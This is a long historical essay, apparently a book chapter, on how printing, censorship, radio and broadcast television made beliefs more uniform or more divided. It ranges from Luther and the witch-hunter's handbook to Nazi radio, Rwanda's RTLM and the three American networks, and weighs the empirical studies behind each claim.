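In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* published an exchange between the two historians. Williams (2004) quotes both sides in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*. Eisenstein complained that Johns skipped hundreds of years and confused the arrival of printing shops in the fifteenth century with that of industrial printing four centuries later. She also thought he treated the shift from script to print as if it had no consequences. Johns denied this and agreed that the beginning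 of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history. He said he meant to supplement her book rather than replace it.

Eisenstein's comparison between print and manuscript holds up fairly well in this dispute. A careless printer repeated the same errors in a thousand copies, whereas a thousand scribes would each have made different ones. Much of Johns's evidence comes from the seventeenth century, when everyone he describes already had printed books, so it can't show that manuscripts were just as uniform. Johns is more convincing about why readers trusted what they read. In a later book review, Johns (2006) wrote that communities achieved uniformity with the press over a long time, though he admitted that nobody on his side had yet written a general history to rival Eisenstein's.

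The errors mattered more in some kinds of text than in others. An astronomer who copied a wrong number from a pirated table could end up with wrong calculations, but readers could still follow Luther's argument in a badly spelled pirated pamphlet.

### A common written German

In 1500, most Europeans who could read had no good common language for sharing texts. Latin was standard across the continent, but only an estimated 1 to 2 percent of people could read it. More people could read the local vernacular, but its spelling and vocabulary varied by region. In the decade before the Reformation, two-thirds of the titles printed in the Holy Roman Empire were still in Latin.

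This is odd, because printers wanted to sell books. Binzel and colleagues' explanation is that someone first had to work out a standard spelling and grammar that readers in many places could follow. Every printer would benefit from that work whoever paid for it, so no single printer had much reason to do so. The Catholic Church had even less reason, since Latin held its organization together and gave its clergy control over who could interpret scripture.

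Luther did much of this work for religious reasons. Earlier German Bibles had followed the Latin word by word in a local dialect, and parts of them made no sense. He translated from Greek and Hebrew, consulted colleagues about word choice, and aimed for German that people in many regions would understand. By 1523, 89 percent of the 390 editions of his works were in German.

To measure the wider effect, Binzel and colleagues counted the vernacular works printed in 154 cities of the Empire in each decade from 1478 to 1577. They then compared the change in cities that became Protestant with the change in those that stayed Catholic.

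| | Religious works in the vernacular | Other works in the vernacular |
|---|---|---|
| Extra increase in Protestant cities, average of the first three decades after 1517 | 48% | 26% |
| Increase in Catholic cities by 1558–1577 | over 50% | over 45% |

Both rows use the decade before the Reformation as their baseline. Before 1517, the two groups of cities had printed similar amounts in the vernacular. Their output in Latin did not diverge afterward, so Protestant cities were not just printing more of everything. The results also hold when the cities near Wittenberg are excluded.

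Two further comparisons by Binzel and colleagues suggest why vernacular printing grew. Catholic cities near a Protestant one increased their religious printing in the vernacular more than remote Catholic cities did, probably because they had to compete for readers. Among German-speaking Protestant cities, the increase was larger where the local dialect resembled Wittenberg's. This is what we would expect if Luther's German was becoming a standard, because the cities that had to adjust least should have adopted it first.

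These counts are indirect evidence about standardization, because they come from a catalog that files each book under the nearest modern language. A text in a northern dialect and one in Bavarian both count as "German". The counts show that people printed more German, but not how quickly the German in those books became uniform. Standardization was certainly slow. Latin titles overtook vernacular ones again for a while in the late sixteenth century, and nobody published a comprehensive German dictionary until 1852.

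A common written German brought Saxon and Swabian readers closer together but separated them from readers elsewhere in Europe. A scholar in Kraków or Lisbon who could read anything written in Latin could not read Luther's German pamphlets. Churchmen had feared that translations would split Christendom into separate communities, each with its own reading of scripture. Within the German-speaking lands, the shared language helped make published views more diverse by letting more people join the argument. Binzel and colleagues report from related work that vernacular printing brought in more varied authors and subjects.

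### From readers to nations

The political scientist Benedict Anderson built a theory of nationalism on this change. In *Imagined Communities* (1983), he called a nation an imagined community because its members think of themselves as belonging together, though even in a small nation most of them will never meet. He wanted to explain how millions of strangers came to feel this way.

In his account, printers looking for customers first sold what they could to the small market of Latin readers, then turned to the much larger market of people who read only their own language. No printer could profitably serve every dialect, so each publishing center settled on a form of the language that people across a wide area could read. People who would have struggled to understand each other's speech could now read the same books. They gradually became aware that many thousands of others read what they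 read, and that foreigners did not. Newspapers later strengthened this awareness, since subscribers knew that a great many strangers were reading the same news on the same morning.

Binzel and colleagues present their results as the first empirical evidence of how vernaculars replaced Latin. The early steps of Anderson's argument depend on that change, but the study did not measure whether people felt German.

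The later steps are harder to defend. Germans had a widely used written language long before they had a nation-state in 1871, and that state left out the German speakers of Austria and Switzerland. Spanish America had a single printed language but broke up into many countries. Anderson knew this, and argued that newspapers there had led readers to think of each colonial province as a unit. He may be right, but his explanation means that a common language was not enough to create a nation and did not determine its borders.

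Other scholars explained nationalism differently. Ernest Gellner thought industrial economies needed workers who could move between jobs and follow written instructions, so state schools gave them a common culture. Anthony D. Smith thought modern nations grew out of much older ethnic groups with their own myths and memories. Partha Chatterjee objected to Anderson's claim that nationalists in Asia and Africa had copied models from Europe and the Americas, because he thought it left colonized peoples nothing of their own to imagine.

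Gellner's emphasis on schools is easy to combine with Anderson's emphasis on printing, because a standard printed language does little for people who can't read it. Luther demanded schools that taught in German, and Binzel and colleagues found that within a few decades Protestant printing cities had opened many more of them than Catholic printing cities had. Print probably made national feeling possible on a large scale, while schools, states and wars did more to decide which nations people ended up in.

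### One catechism for each church

To create a common identity, the churches wrote down what their members should believe and had them memorize it.

A confession, in this sense, is a church's official statement of its doctrine. A catechism teaches that doctrine to children and ordinary adults through short questions and answers. Luther published two catechisms in 1529, and the Lutheran princes presented their confession at Augsburg in 1530. The Calvinists of the Palatinate produced the Heidelberg Catechism in 1563, and the Catholic Church issued a catechism for its parish priests in 1566, after the Council of Trent. Catechisms existed before printing, but printing made it possible to put the same one into thousands of parishes and schools at once.

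Eisenstein saw that this worked against the habit of comparing authorities. Scholars with large libraries met more contradictions than before, but a family with only a Bible, a catechism and some religious tracts to read met fewer. She thought a "narrowly focused piety" had developed alongside the broad new scholarship.

A shared catechism should make beliefs within a church more alike, while rival catechisms increase the differences between churches. Two villagers with vague and rather different ideas about the bread and wine at Mass should have moved closer together if both learned the Lutheran catechism. If one learned the Catholic catechism instead, they would have ended up with precise beliefs that contradicted each other.

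Confessions also sorted people into groups with similar opinions, because each one tied together positions on the Mass, the saints, the pope and the marriage of priests. A person might otherwise have agreed with one group on some of these questions and with another group on the rest.

It is uncertain how much of this teaching people absorbed. Lutheran churches sent inspectors around the parishes, and the historian Gerald Strauss found their reports full of complaints that villagers could neither recite nor explain the catechism, even decades after its introduction. His critics reply that inspectors were looking for faults. The texts and official answers became uniform, but beliefs within each church probably converged more slowly and less completely.

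### Agreement on an error: the witch-hunter's handbook

Standardization doesn't favor true beliefs over false ones. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. People had believed in witches for centuries, but their ideas were loosely defined and varied from place to place, and the authorities had seldom done much about witchcraft. In the fifteenth century some theologians developed a more alarming theory, that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring to destroy Christian society.

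At first few people outside the clergy knew of the theory. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor whom other churchmen had obstructed, published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"). He combined the theory with practical instructions for finding, questioning and convicting witches, and urged ordinary judges to use torture and hearsay that their courts normally restricted. He also printed endorsements with it, including a papal bull and the approval of Cologne's theologians. As Johns would expect, institutions vouched for the book to its readers, even though the theory in it was a delusion.

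Three sociologists tested whether the *Malleus* helped to spread witch trials. They recorded the year of the first known trial, if any, in 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire between 1400 and 1650. About a quarter of the cities had one. They located 28 editions of the *Malleus*, from nine cities. They then estimated how the chance of a first trial changed with recent editions, earlier trials nearby, trade links, religious battles, weather and the form of city government.

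Printers had published an average of about one edition in the previous ten years. When they had published nearly three, a city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30 percent higher, though still small in any single year. Trials in nearby cities and more trading partners also raised the odds. Unusual weather, which many historians have blamed for the search for scapegoats, made no detectable difference.

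The link with trials appeared over ten years but not over five, which fits the idea that magistrates needed time to absorb the book. There is also direct evidence that officials used it. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when considering charges against local people, and officials in Trier relied on it explicitly in the early 1580s.

The statistical link is weaker evidence than it may sound, however. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the 30 percent figure comes from comparing periods, and anything else that made witch-hunting more common in the periods with more editions could have contributed. A city's distance from the places that printed the *Malleus* is a better test, but it had no effect. The sociologists reasonably point out that books travel easily, so distance may not have mattered much, but distance would also have had no effect if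 the book had no influence.

Printers might also have issued the *Malleus* because people already wanted to hunt witches. If so, the nine cities that printed it should have held many trials themselves, but only five did, and three of those had none after 1489. This counts against purely local demand, though printers could still have been responding to customers elsewhere. The influence of neighboring trials is easier to believe, because it varies from city to city in the same year.

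Catechisms had made each church more uniform and the churches more different from one another. But the theory of witchcraft spread among both Protestants and Catholics, whose magistrates came to fear the same imaginary conspiracy. Not all of them acted on it, since roughly three-quarters of the cities have no recorded trial. Self-governing cities were more likely to begin hunting witches, while Hanseatic towns were much less likely to.

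## Who controls the channel: censorship, licensing and radio

Luther's pamphlets spread partly because the Holy Roman Empire's many governments failed to stop them. From the 1540s, Catholic authorities tried to control printers more systematically. Their success varied from place to place, though printers everywhere used much the same equipment.

### The Index of Prohibited Books

Popes began trying to regulate printing in 1479, when Sixtus IV authorized the University of Cologne to penalize anyone who printed or sold heretical books. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert recount in *Freedom of the Press?* (2021) that these early orders usually condemned particular books or authors. In 1544 the University of Paris published the first formal "index", a systematic list of forbidden works and authors. Louvain followed in 1546 and Venice in 1549, and the Inquisitions of Portugal and Spain issued their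 own.

The first Roman Index, published in 1559, condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion and were listed because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers protested, and in 1564 a papal commission replaced the Index with a revised list and a set of general rules for judging other books.

Church law distinguishes between examining a book before printing and suppressing it afterward, as Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* explains. Catholic authorities did both. In Venice, officials searched the customs house, shops and storehouses, fined booksellers who had forbidden books, and burned the stock. Printers who cooperated could prosper. According to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*, Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of an approved prayer book and also printed the official text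 of the Mass. The Church used the press to make Catholic worship more uniform while suppressing rival texts.

Rome considered its Index binding on all Catholics but depended on local rulers to enforce it. Bavaria, Portugal and what is now Belgium adopted the 1564 rules. France and most of Germany did not, and Spain kept its own lists.

### What the Index did to printing

Becker and colleagues matched the 2,118 authors named in the sixteenth-century Indexes to a catalog of about 710,000 editions printed by 1650. They asked whether each established author had anything printed in a given city in a given decade. They then compared how this changed for authors condemned in an Index and for authors who were not, in cities within 500 kilometers of where that Index was issued.

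Before the Paris Index, an author who would later appear on it had a 2.3 percent chance of being in print in any one city and decade. The Index lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Most of the Indexes worked better under the government that had issued them:

| Index | Chance of being in print before the Index | Fall within the same state (points) | Fall elsewhere (points) |
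|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The starting figures are averages over all the cities in each comparison. Printers in Venetian territory had presumably published more of these authors than printers elsewhere, so the fall there can exceed 1.9 points.

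The Spanish Index made almost no difference, probably because the Spanish Inquisition had been prosecuting authors and printers for decades and left little to suppress. The Roman Index and a later one from Parma had no measurable effect on Protestant authors, whom nearby printers were hardly publishing by then. Both indexes reduced the printing of other condemned authors, including dissenters within the Catholic Church. Becker and colleagues suggest that this kept such dissent from growing into another breakaway movement.

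These figures probably overstate the loss to readers. The catalog may omit printers who put out forbidden books under false names or whose whole editions the authorities burned. Printing also moved beyond the censors' reach. Paris lost business to Dutch printers and to Lyon and other provincial towns, where the Paris theologians could not enforce their rules. In the Empire's Protestant cities, condemned authors accounted for about 60 percent of output around 1517 and stayed near that level until 1550.

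A list of banned books that Catholic printers obeyed and Protestant printers ignored would have reduced the variety of published views within Catholic territories while increasing the difference between Catholic and Protestant territories. Rival catechisms had done the same, but here the authorities did so by removing books.

### From missing books to missing ideas

Censorship can also change what people decide to write. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in modern library catalogs. The median scholar active in Italy in 1470–1539 had 93 publications, compared with 77 in Britain and Ireland. By 1680–1749, the median had fallen to 27 in Italy and risen to 137 in Britain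 and Ireland.

By this measure, the censored scholars of the sixteenth century were much better than the uncensored ones. The gap later shrank, and so did the share of scholars the Church censored. Either the best authors had moved to safer subjects or the Church had changed its policy, and the counts alone can't show which.

Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model of how Church censorship affects later authors. In the model, each generation of authors draws ideas from the previous generation's books. If the Church removes some unorthodox books, the next generation has fewer good unorthodox ideas to build on. More people then choose orthodox work, which leaves even fewer unorthodox books for the generation after that.

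They estimate that the Church censored 18 percent of non-conformist books, and that this was enough to reduce the share of non-conformist authors from 52 percent in 1470–1550 to 29 percent in 1680–1750. On its own, removing 18 percent of one side's books three times in a row would cut that side's share only from 52 to about 37 percent. The rest of the fall has to come from people changing what they work on.

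Without censorship, they conclude, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher, which is not the same as 43 percent more books. About half the effect came from talented people moving to orthodox work. If Italian incomes had not fallen by about a fifth, the same average would have been only 12 percent higher.

The data show a decline in publications, but the estimate of how much censorship contributed depends on the model. We can't observe Italy without the Index, and war, plague and the shift of trade to the Atlantic also hurt Italy in the same centuries. The estimate is most useful for illustrating how fairly light censorship could have large effects if it lasted for generations.

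### England without licensers

England's controls on printing collapsed suddenly. From 1557 the Crown had given a guild, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly on printing, and in return the guild hunted down illegal presses. The Star Chamber, a royal court, punished offenders. Parliament abolished that court in July 1641, during its quarrel with Charles I, and for about two years hardly anyone enforced the rules.

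Fewer than 900 titles survive from 1640, compared with about 2,000 from 1641 and about 4,000 from 1642. Printers used the same kind of wooden hand press throughout. Many of the new titles were short pamphlets, and weekly papers began to report on Parliament. Over the next decade the Levellers demanded votes for most men, the Diggers wanted to farm the land in common, and the Quakers worshipped without clergy.

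The collapse of control over printing can't explain all of this output. The king was also losing his authority, the bishops had lost their courts, and civil war broke out in 1642, which gave people a lot to argue about. But illegal presses had operated before 1641 without producing nearly as much, so the loss of enforcement probably mattered as well as the rise in demand.

Parliament disliked the results and brought back licensing in 1643. John Milton attacked the decision the next year in *Areopagitica*, which he published without a license. After the monarchy returned, Parliament passed an act in 1662 that again required approval before printing and was meant to reduce the number of master printers in London to twenty.

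That act lapsed for good in 1695. Members of Parliament complained more about the guild's monopoly, the searches of private houses and the delays to trade than about the principle of censorship. Several new London newspapers appeared within months. Norwich had its own paper by about 1701, and London had a daily in 1702. Whig and Tory writers were soon attacking each other in rival periodicals.

The government could still punish authors after publication. In 1703 a court sent Daniel Defoe to the pillory for a pamphlet that mocked the High Church party. But prosecutors had to find the author and win a case, usually after people had read the work, whereas a licenser could stop a book simply by not approving it.

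### Radio moves into fewer hands

Radio developed in the opposite direction, from many speakers to few. Before the First World War, American amateurs built their own transmitters and talked to whoever could hear them. By the end of 1922 the United States had more than 500 broadcasting stations, whose owners included department stores, newspapers, churches and universities.

Unlike printing presses, two radio stations interfere with each other if they use the same frequency in the same area. Somebody had to decide who could use each frequency, which gave governments a strong reason to license transmitters. In 1927 the United States set up a commission to allocate frequencies, and it gave the best ones mostly to well-funded commercial stations. Many university stations closed. NBC and CBS linked local stations by telephone line into national networks. These networks may have reduced political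 polarization, as network television later did.

In Britain the BBC had a monopoly, first as a private company and from 1927 as a public corporation. In Germany the post office controlled the regional broadcasting companies. The Soviet Union put wired loudspeakers in many homes that played only what the authorities sent.

A radio audience was also easier to dominate than a reading public. Families could buy a cheap receiver, but they could not reply on air without a transmitter. Because listeners did not need to be able to read, one speaker could address a whole country directly, without intermediaries like the priests who had read Luther's pamphlets and explained them to their parishioners.

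### German radio before and after January 1933

The clearest evidence about control comes from Germany, where new people took charge of radio within a few weeks while the transmitters and most of the listeners stayed the same. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) examines how radio affected support for the Nazi party before and after that change.

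The researchers used signal strength as an instrumental variable because radio owners tended to be richer and more urban than people without radios, so comparing the two groups directly would not have isolated the effect of radio. They estimated signal strength in each district from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain between them and the district, and adjusted for other differences between districts.

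At the end of the 1920s, Germany's democratic Weimar government introduced political radio news that favored itself, and it kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. The Nazi share of the vote still rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930 and 37 percent in July 1932, but Adena and colleagues found that it rose more slowly where people had access to radio.

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933. In the five weeks before Germany voted again on March 5, the new government filled the radio with Nazi speeches and rallies. Access to radio, which had previously hurt the Nazis, now helped them.

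| Period | What radio broadcast | Effect of access to radio |
|---|---|---|
| From about 1929 until Hitler's appointment | News favorable to the Weimar government | Slower growth in the Nazi vote |
| Campaign of early 1933 | Nazi campaign propaganda | More support for the Nazis |
| Consolidation of the dictatorship | Nazi propaganda | More new party members |
| Established Nazi rule | Antisemitic propaganda | More antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews |

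The reversal weakens the usual objection to this kind of study, which is that districts with good reception may have differed from others in some way that nobody recorded. If they had been more liberal, for example, radio would have seemed to hurt the Nazis in 1930, but it should have seemed to hurt them in 1933 too. A hidden difference could explain the results only if its own effect had reversed at about the same time.

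That is still possible, because more than radio changed in 1933. Stormtroopers beat up opponents, and after the Reichstag building burned on February 27, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists. If the terror was worst where reception was good, the study would wrongly attribute some of the terror's effect to radio. The earlier finding, that radio slowed the Nazis while their opponents controlled it, does not have this problem.

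### The same broadcasts in different towns

Once the Nazis were securely in power, they used radio to spread hatred of Jews. Adena and colleagues found that, on average, the broadcasts led more ordinary people to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities, but in some places they had the opposite effect.

The broadcasts increased hostility toward Jews most where antisemitism had historically been strong, and reduced it where antisemitism had been weak. Antisemitism had long varied across Germany. For example, only some towns had massacred their Jewish residents during the Black Death, and antisemitic parties before the First World War won far more votes in some districts than in others.

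The propaganda widened the gap between these places even though it urged every listener toward the same view. The broadcasters presumably wanted everyone to agree with them, and a study of only the national average would have suggested that they were succeeding. People who already distrusted Jews may have taken the broadcasts as confirmation, while others may have become more suspicious of the government or more sympathetic to its victims. This explanation is a guess, because the data show only what people did.

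The dictatorship also made it hard to know what people believed. It closed opposition newspapers and jailed critics, so the views Germans could publish became far more alike. Their private views may have stayed more varied, and the different reactions to antisemitic propaganda suggest that their attitudes toward Jews did.

### Father Coughlin

A broadcaster could have a large effect without controlling a whole country's radio. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had about 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s. After CBS dropped him in 1931, he bought time on independent stations and built his own network. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but was denouncing him by the 1936 election. He mixed economic populism with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism.

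Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, found that exposure to the broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote in 1936. He estimated the effect using differences in signal strength caused by hills and other terrain. According to an earlier abstract of the work, on ScienceNews' *Tianyi Wang* page, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points.

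In an interview on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang gave a persuasion rate of about 28 percent. That compares with 11 percent for Fox News in an earlier study and between 6 and 20 percent for most news media. A persuasion rate is the share of an audience that a message wins over, leaving out those who would have agreed without it:

persuasion rate = people the message wins over ÷ people in the audience who would not have agreed anyway

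If 100 people listen and 40 of them would have opposed Roosevelt anyway, a rate of 28 percent means that Coughlin persuaded about 17 of the other 60. This is compatible with a drop of only two points in Roosevelt's vote share because better reception did not make everyone in a county listen. If 60 percent of voters would otherwise have chosen Roosevelt, about 12 extra listeners per 100 voters would lower his share by two points.

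Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states anyway, and the candidate Coughlin backed got about 2 percent of the vote. As in Germany, the effects depended on the audience's prior attitudes. Wang found larger effects among Catholics, who had more reason to trust a priest. The effects also lasted after Coughlin left the air, and places with more exposure to him were more likely to form a local branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund.

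Broadcasters did more to silence Coughlin than voters did. In 1939 their national association adopted a code that discouraged stations from selling time to controversial speakers. His stations dropped him, and he was off the air by the end of 1940. A printer with his views could have bought another press, but Coughlin needed licensed stations to carry his broadcasts.

### Rwanda before and after the genocide

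Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) broadcast in Rwanda from July 1993 to July 1994. It had close ties to the Hutu-led government and called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, combined maps of the station's coverage with records of prosecutions for genocide in each village. Rwanda is very hilly, so neighboring villages could have very different reception.

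Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the station led about 51,000 perpetrators to take part, accounting for roughly 10 percent of the overall violence. It also increased militia violence in villages near those with reception, and he attributes more militia violence to this spread than to the direct effect of hearing the station. Comparing only villages with and without a signal would underestimate the harm, because it would treat those without one as unaffected.

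Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* discusses political scientist Scott Straus's view that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. That is compatible with the estimate, because a broadcast could have added 10 percent to a massacre that soldiers, officials and militias were already organizing, even if it would have had no such effect in peacetime. A more serious problem for the estimate is that coverage maps show only who could have listened. If few villagers had working radios or tuned in to RTLM, something else might explain the difference between villages.

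After the genocide, a new government led by Tutsi former rebels took control of the airwaves. According to WNYC Studios' *The Power of Reconciliation*, the state-run Radio Rwanda was for ten years the country's only station broadcasting in Kinyarwanda, the language nearly all Rwandans speak. The station told listeners to think of themselves as Rwandans and not as Hutu or Tutsi.

Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, also used the hills to compare people with more and less exposure to the new government's broadcasts. In experiments, people with more exposure thought less in ethnic terms, trusted the other ethnic group more and were more willing to meet its members face to face.

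Rwandans had good reason to tell researchers what the government wanted to hear. *Is Kagame succeeding at nation-building?* (Opalo, 2018) quotes a passage in which Blouin and Mukand acknowledge that reconciliation is hard to judge when the state controls the media and manages how it is portrayed. They therefore observed how people behaved toward each other as well as what they said, and concluded that the improvement was more than cosmetic. This doesn't show that Rwandans came to agree about their government, which gave its critics little chance to broadcast.

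### When the other side controls the channel

East Germany's government ran its own television but could not keep out West Germany's, which most East Germans could watch. Those who couldn't lived mainly around Dresden in the southeast and in part of the northeast, too far from the nearest Western transmitter. Many scholars would have expected uncensored news to turn viewers against a dictatorship.

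Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested this with survey data that the East German authorities had kept secret. They used the gaps in reception as a natural experiment. People who could get the Western channels were more content with life in East Germany, and more supportive of its government, than people who could not.

The likely explanation is that people watched mainly for entertainment. Western films and serials made evenings in a dull and restrictive country more pleasant, and this outweighed any effect the news had on viewers' opinion of the regime. West German broadcasters decided what to send, but they could not control which programs East Germans watched or why. The result applies to the period before the regime began to collapse in 1989, and the same channels could have had a different effect once they showed crowds of protesters in Leipzig.

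By the 1980s some East German officials seem to have reached a similar view. Around Dresden they increasingly tolerated large shared antennas that residents had put up to get Western programs.

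## Few channels and a shared audience: broadcast television

Unlike East Germany, where the government ran television, the United States had three private companies competing for viewers. Yet for about thirty years their evening news programs were very much alike. Matthews quotes figures from the historian Charles Ponce de Leon for the television sets that people had on around dinnertime. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of those sets were showing the news on NBC, CBS or ABC, and a decade later 75 percent still were. These figures leave out households with the set switched off, but no American newspaper had ever reached so much of the country at once.

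### Why there were only three networks

Most of the cost of a television program, like that of a page of set type, comes before the first copy. Besen, Krattenmaker and colleagues (1984), in *Misregulating Television*, explain how this favored national networks. No single transmitter could reach even a tenth of Americans, so every area needed its own station. But once a company had made a program for New York, showing it in Los Angeles cost little more than sending it there. A network could spread the cost of an expensive program over stations across the country, and a local station working alone could seldom match it.

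Printing had similar economics, but anyone with enough money could set up a press. A television station also needed a frequency, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed American stations, gave out few frequencies. From 1948 to 1952 it issued no new licenses while it worked out how to allocate frequencies. According to Ponce de Leon's *That's the Way It Is*, four-fifths of the areas with television in 1948 had only one or two stations, and it made sense for those stations to sign up with NBC or CBS. ABC got the fewest and poorest stations, and a fourth network, DuMont, closed in 1955.

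The plan that ended the freeze made a fourth network almost impossible. The FCC set aside a limited band for television. It tried to give each community its own station, which left fewer for the big cities, and it mixed strong VHF channels with weaker UHF ones in the same areas. Besen and colleagues calculated that even in 1980 a fourth network using the leftover stations could have reached at most 63.6 percent of homes with television. They also cite studies suggesting that at least one more network could have made money with equally good stations. A lack of viewers or advertisers therefore probably did not keep the number at three.

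### A model of program choice

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner, writing about radio, explained why three channels often would not serve three different audiences, even though in principle they could.

Suppose three channels compete for 100 viewers, of whom 70 want mainstream programs, 20 want a second kind and 10 want a third. Viewers watch only the kind they want, and channels showing the same kind split its viewers equally. Advertisers pay the same for every viewer, so a channel with more viewers earns more. If all three channels show mainstream programs, each gets 70 ÷ 3 = 23.3 viewers. A channel that switched to another kind would get at most 20, so none switches, and 30 viewers have nothing they want to watch.

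The table shows how many viewers each additional channel could expect from each kind of program:

| New channel | Mainstream | Second kind | Third kind | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 23.3 | 20 | 10 | Mainstream |
| Fourth | 17.5 | 20 | 10 | Second kind |
| Fifth | 17.5 | 10 | 10 | Mainstream |
| Sixth | 14 | 10 | 10 | Mainstream |
| Seventh | 11.7 | 10 | 10 | Mainstream |
| Eighth | 10 | 10 | 10 | Any of them |

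The fourth channel serves the group of 20. The eighth gets 10 viewers whichever group it serves, so the smallest group's first channel might be the eighth, ninth or tenth.

This result depends on how lopsided people's tastes are. All three channels stay mainstream only if the largest group is more than three times the size of the next one. With groups of 50, 30 and 20, one of the three would switch immediately. In this model, having few channels exaggerates an existing majority.

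A single company that owned all three channels would gain nothing by competing with itself, so it would offer one channel of each kind and reach all 100 viewers. Steiner's model therefore suggests that a monopoly can provide more variety than competition. *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (Beebe, 1977) gives counterexamples. The conclusion is especially doubtful if people will settle for their second choice. If everyone watches mainstream programs when their first choice isn't on, a monopolist can keep the whole audience with mainstream programs alone. It would also take more channels before competitors offered anything different, because a fourth mainstream channel would get 25 viewers and a channel of the second kind still only 20.

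The same reasoning applies to political slant. Spitzer's *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* gives the example of a town with three stations and 1,000 viewers, of whom 700 want moderate news, 150 liberal and 150 conservative. People watch for ten hours a month if a station suits them, and spend one of those hours sampling stations that don't. If all three stations are moderate, each gets 2,333 viewer-hours a month. A station that turned conservative would get 2,050, including the hours moderates spent sampling it. All three therefore stay moderate, and the 300 liberals and conservatives don't watch.

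Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Public Goods*, find such conclusions intuitively appealing but distrust them, because the older models fix the number of advertisements and their price per viewer in advance. Broadcasters actually choose how many advertisements to run, which affects both their audience and what advertisers will pay. The exact thresholds in the table are therefore not reliable predictions, although a third of a very large audience can still be worth more to a broadcaster than all of a small one.

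### Sponsors, licenses and official sources

Advertisers could also influence the news more directly. R. J. Reynolds, which made Camel cigarettes, paid for NBC's *Camel News Caravan*. The newsreader sat at a desk with the Camel logo and sometimes smoked on air. Reynolds sold cigarettes to people of all political views, so it had good reason not to pay for a program that annoyed some of them.

To renew their licenses, stations also had to show the FCC that some of their programs served the public interest. Ponce de Leon says the FCC enforced this rather loosely, but news was a convenient way to comply. Sig Mickelson, who ran CBS News in the 1950s, said news helped with "maintaining favorable government relations". Under its fairness doctrine, the FCC also expected stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues. A station that broadcast a strong opinion might have to give airtime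 to people who disagreed, which gave stations a reason to avoid strong opinions.

The networks also relied on many of the same sources. NBC's early newscasts used film from the American government and military, foreign news agencies and its own camera crews. In a passage that Matthews quotes, Ponce de Leon writes that politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organizations dominated the coverage. As a result, nearly everyone important seemed to hold views within a narrow range. An editor at any network who wanted to appear neutral could quote a Democratic senator and a Republican one. If both senators supported a policy, its opponents might not appear at all.

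### News for people who weren't looking for it

A narrow range of programs doesn't matter much if few people watch them. The networks reached people with little interest in politics partly because those people had nothing else to watch.

*Post-Broadcast Democracy*, by the political scientist Markus Prior, describes television viewing in 1970. The average household had its set on for six hours a day and could receive about half a dozen channels, some of them badly. The three networks and their stations accounted for 80 percent of all viewing. Two-thirds of homes had only one set, and viewers generally had to cross the room to change the channel. In the early evening, when the networks showed the news, three-quarters of the people with their sets on watched it.

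Prior builds on an example from the economist Anthony Downs. People who went to the cinema for the main film often sat through a newsreel they would have preferred to skip, and learned something anyway. Such incidental exposure is common when people can't get exactly what they want, and becomes rarer as their options improve. The second-choice version of Steiner's model is therefore more realistic for television in this period, since many viewers who wanted entertainment evidently settled for news.

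The chapter *Broadcast Television, Political Knowledge, and Turnout* (Prior, 2007) argues that television made Americans more alike in what they knew about politics and in how likely they were to vote. People who had found newspapers too difficult or dull now saw politicians on television at home. About 60 percent of households watched the 1960 debates between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon.

This would be convergence in knowledge and participation, which is different from convergence in opinion. Two viewers who learned from the news that Congress had cut taxes could still disagree about whether it should have. But Prior also gives a reason elections might have become more moderate. People with little interest in politics tend to have weaker party loyalties, and some of them vote only when a campaign reaches them. If television persuaded more of them to vote, party loyalty would have decided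 fewer elections.

### American politicians become less extreme

*Media and Polarization* (Campante and Hojman, 2013) provides the best evidence that television reduced political polarization. It compares American counties that got television early with those that got it later. Television usually reached big, rich cities first, which makes a simple comparison misleading. But the Second World War and the FCC's freeze delayed stations in many places for reasons that had little to do with local politics, so the staggered roll-out works as a natural experiment.

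In an earlier draft, Campante and Hojman (2010) placed each county's representative in Congress on a left-right scale based on roll-call votes. They then measured how far that representative was from the average across all counties in the same year. The data cover 1940 to the late 1960s, and the comparison adjusts for permanent differences between counties and for trends in each region.

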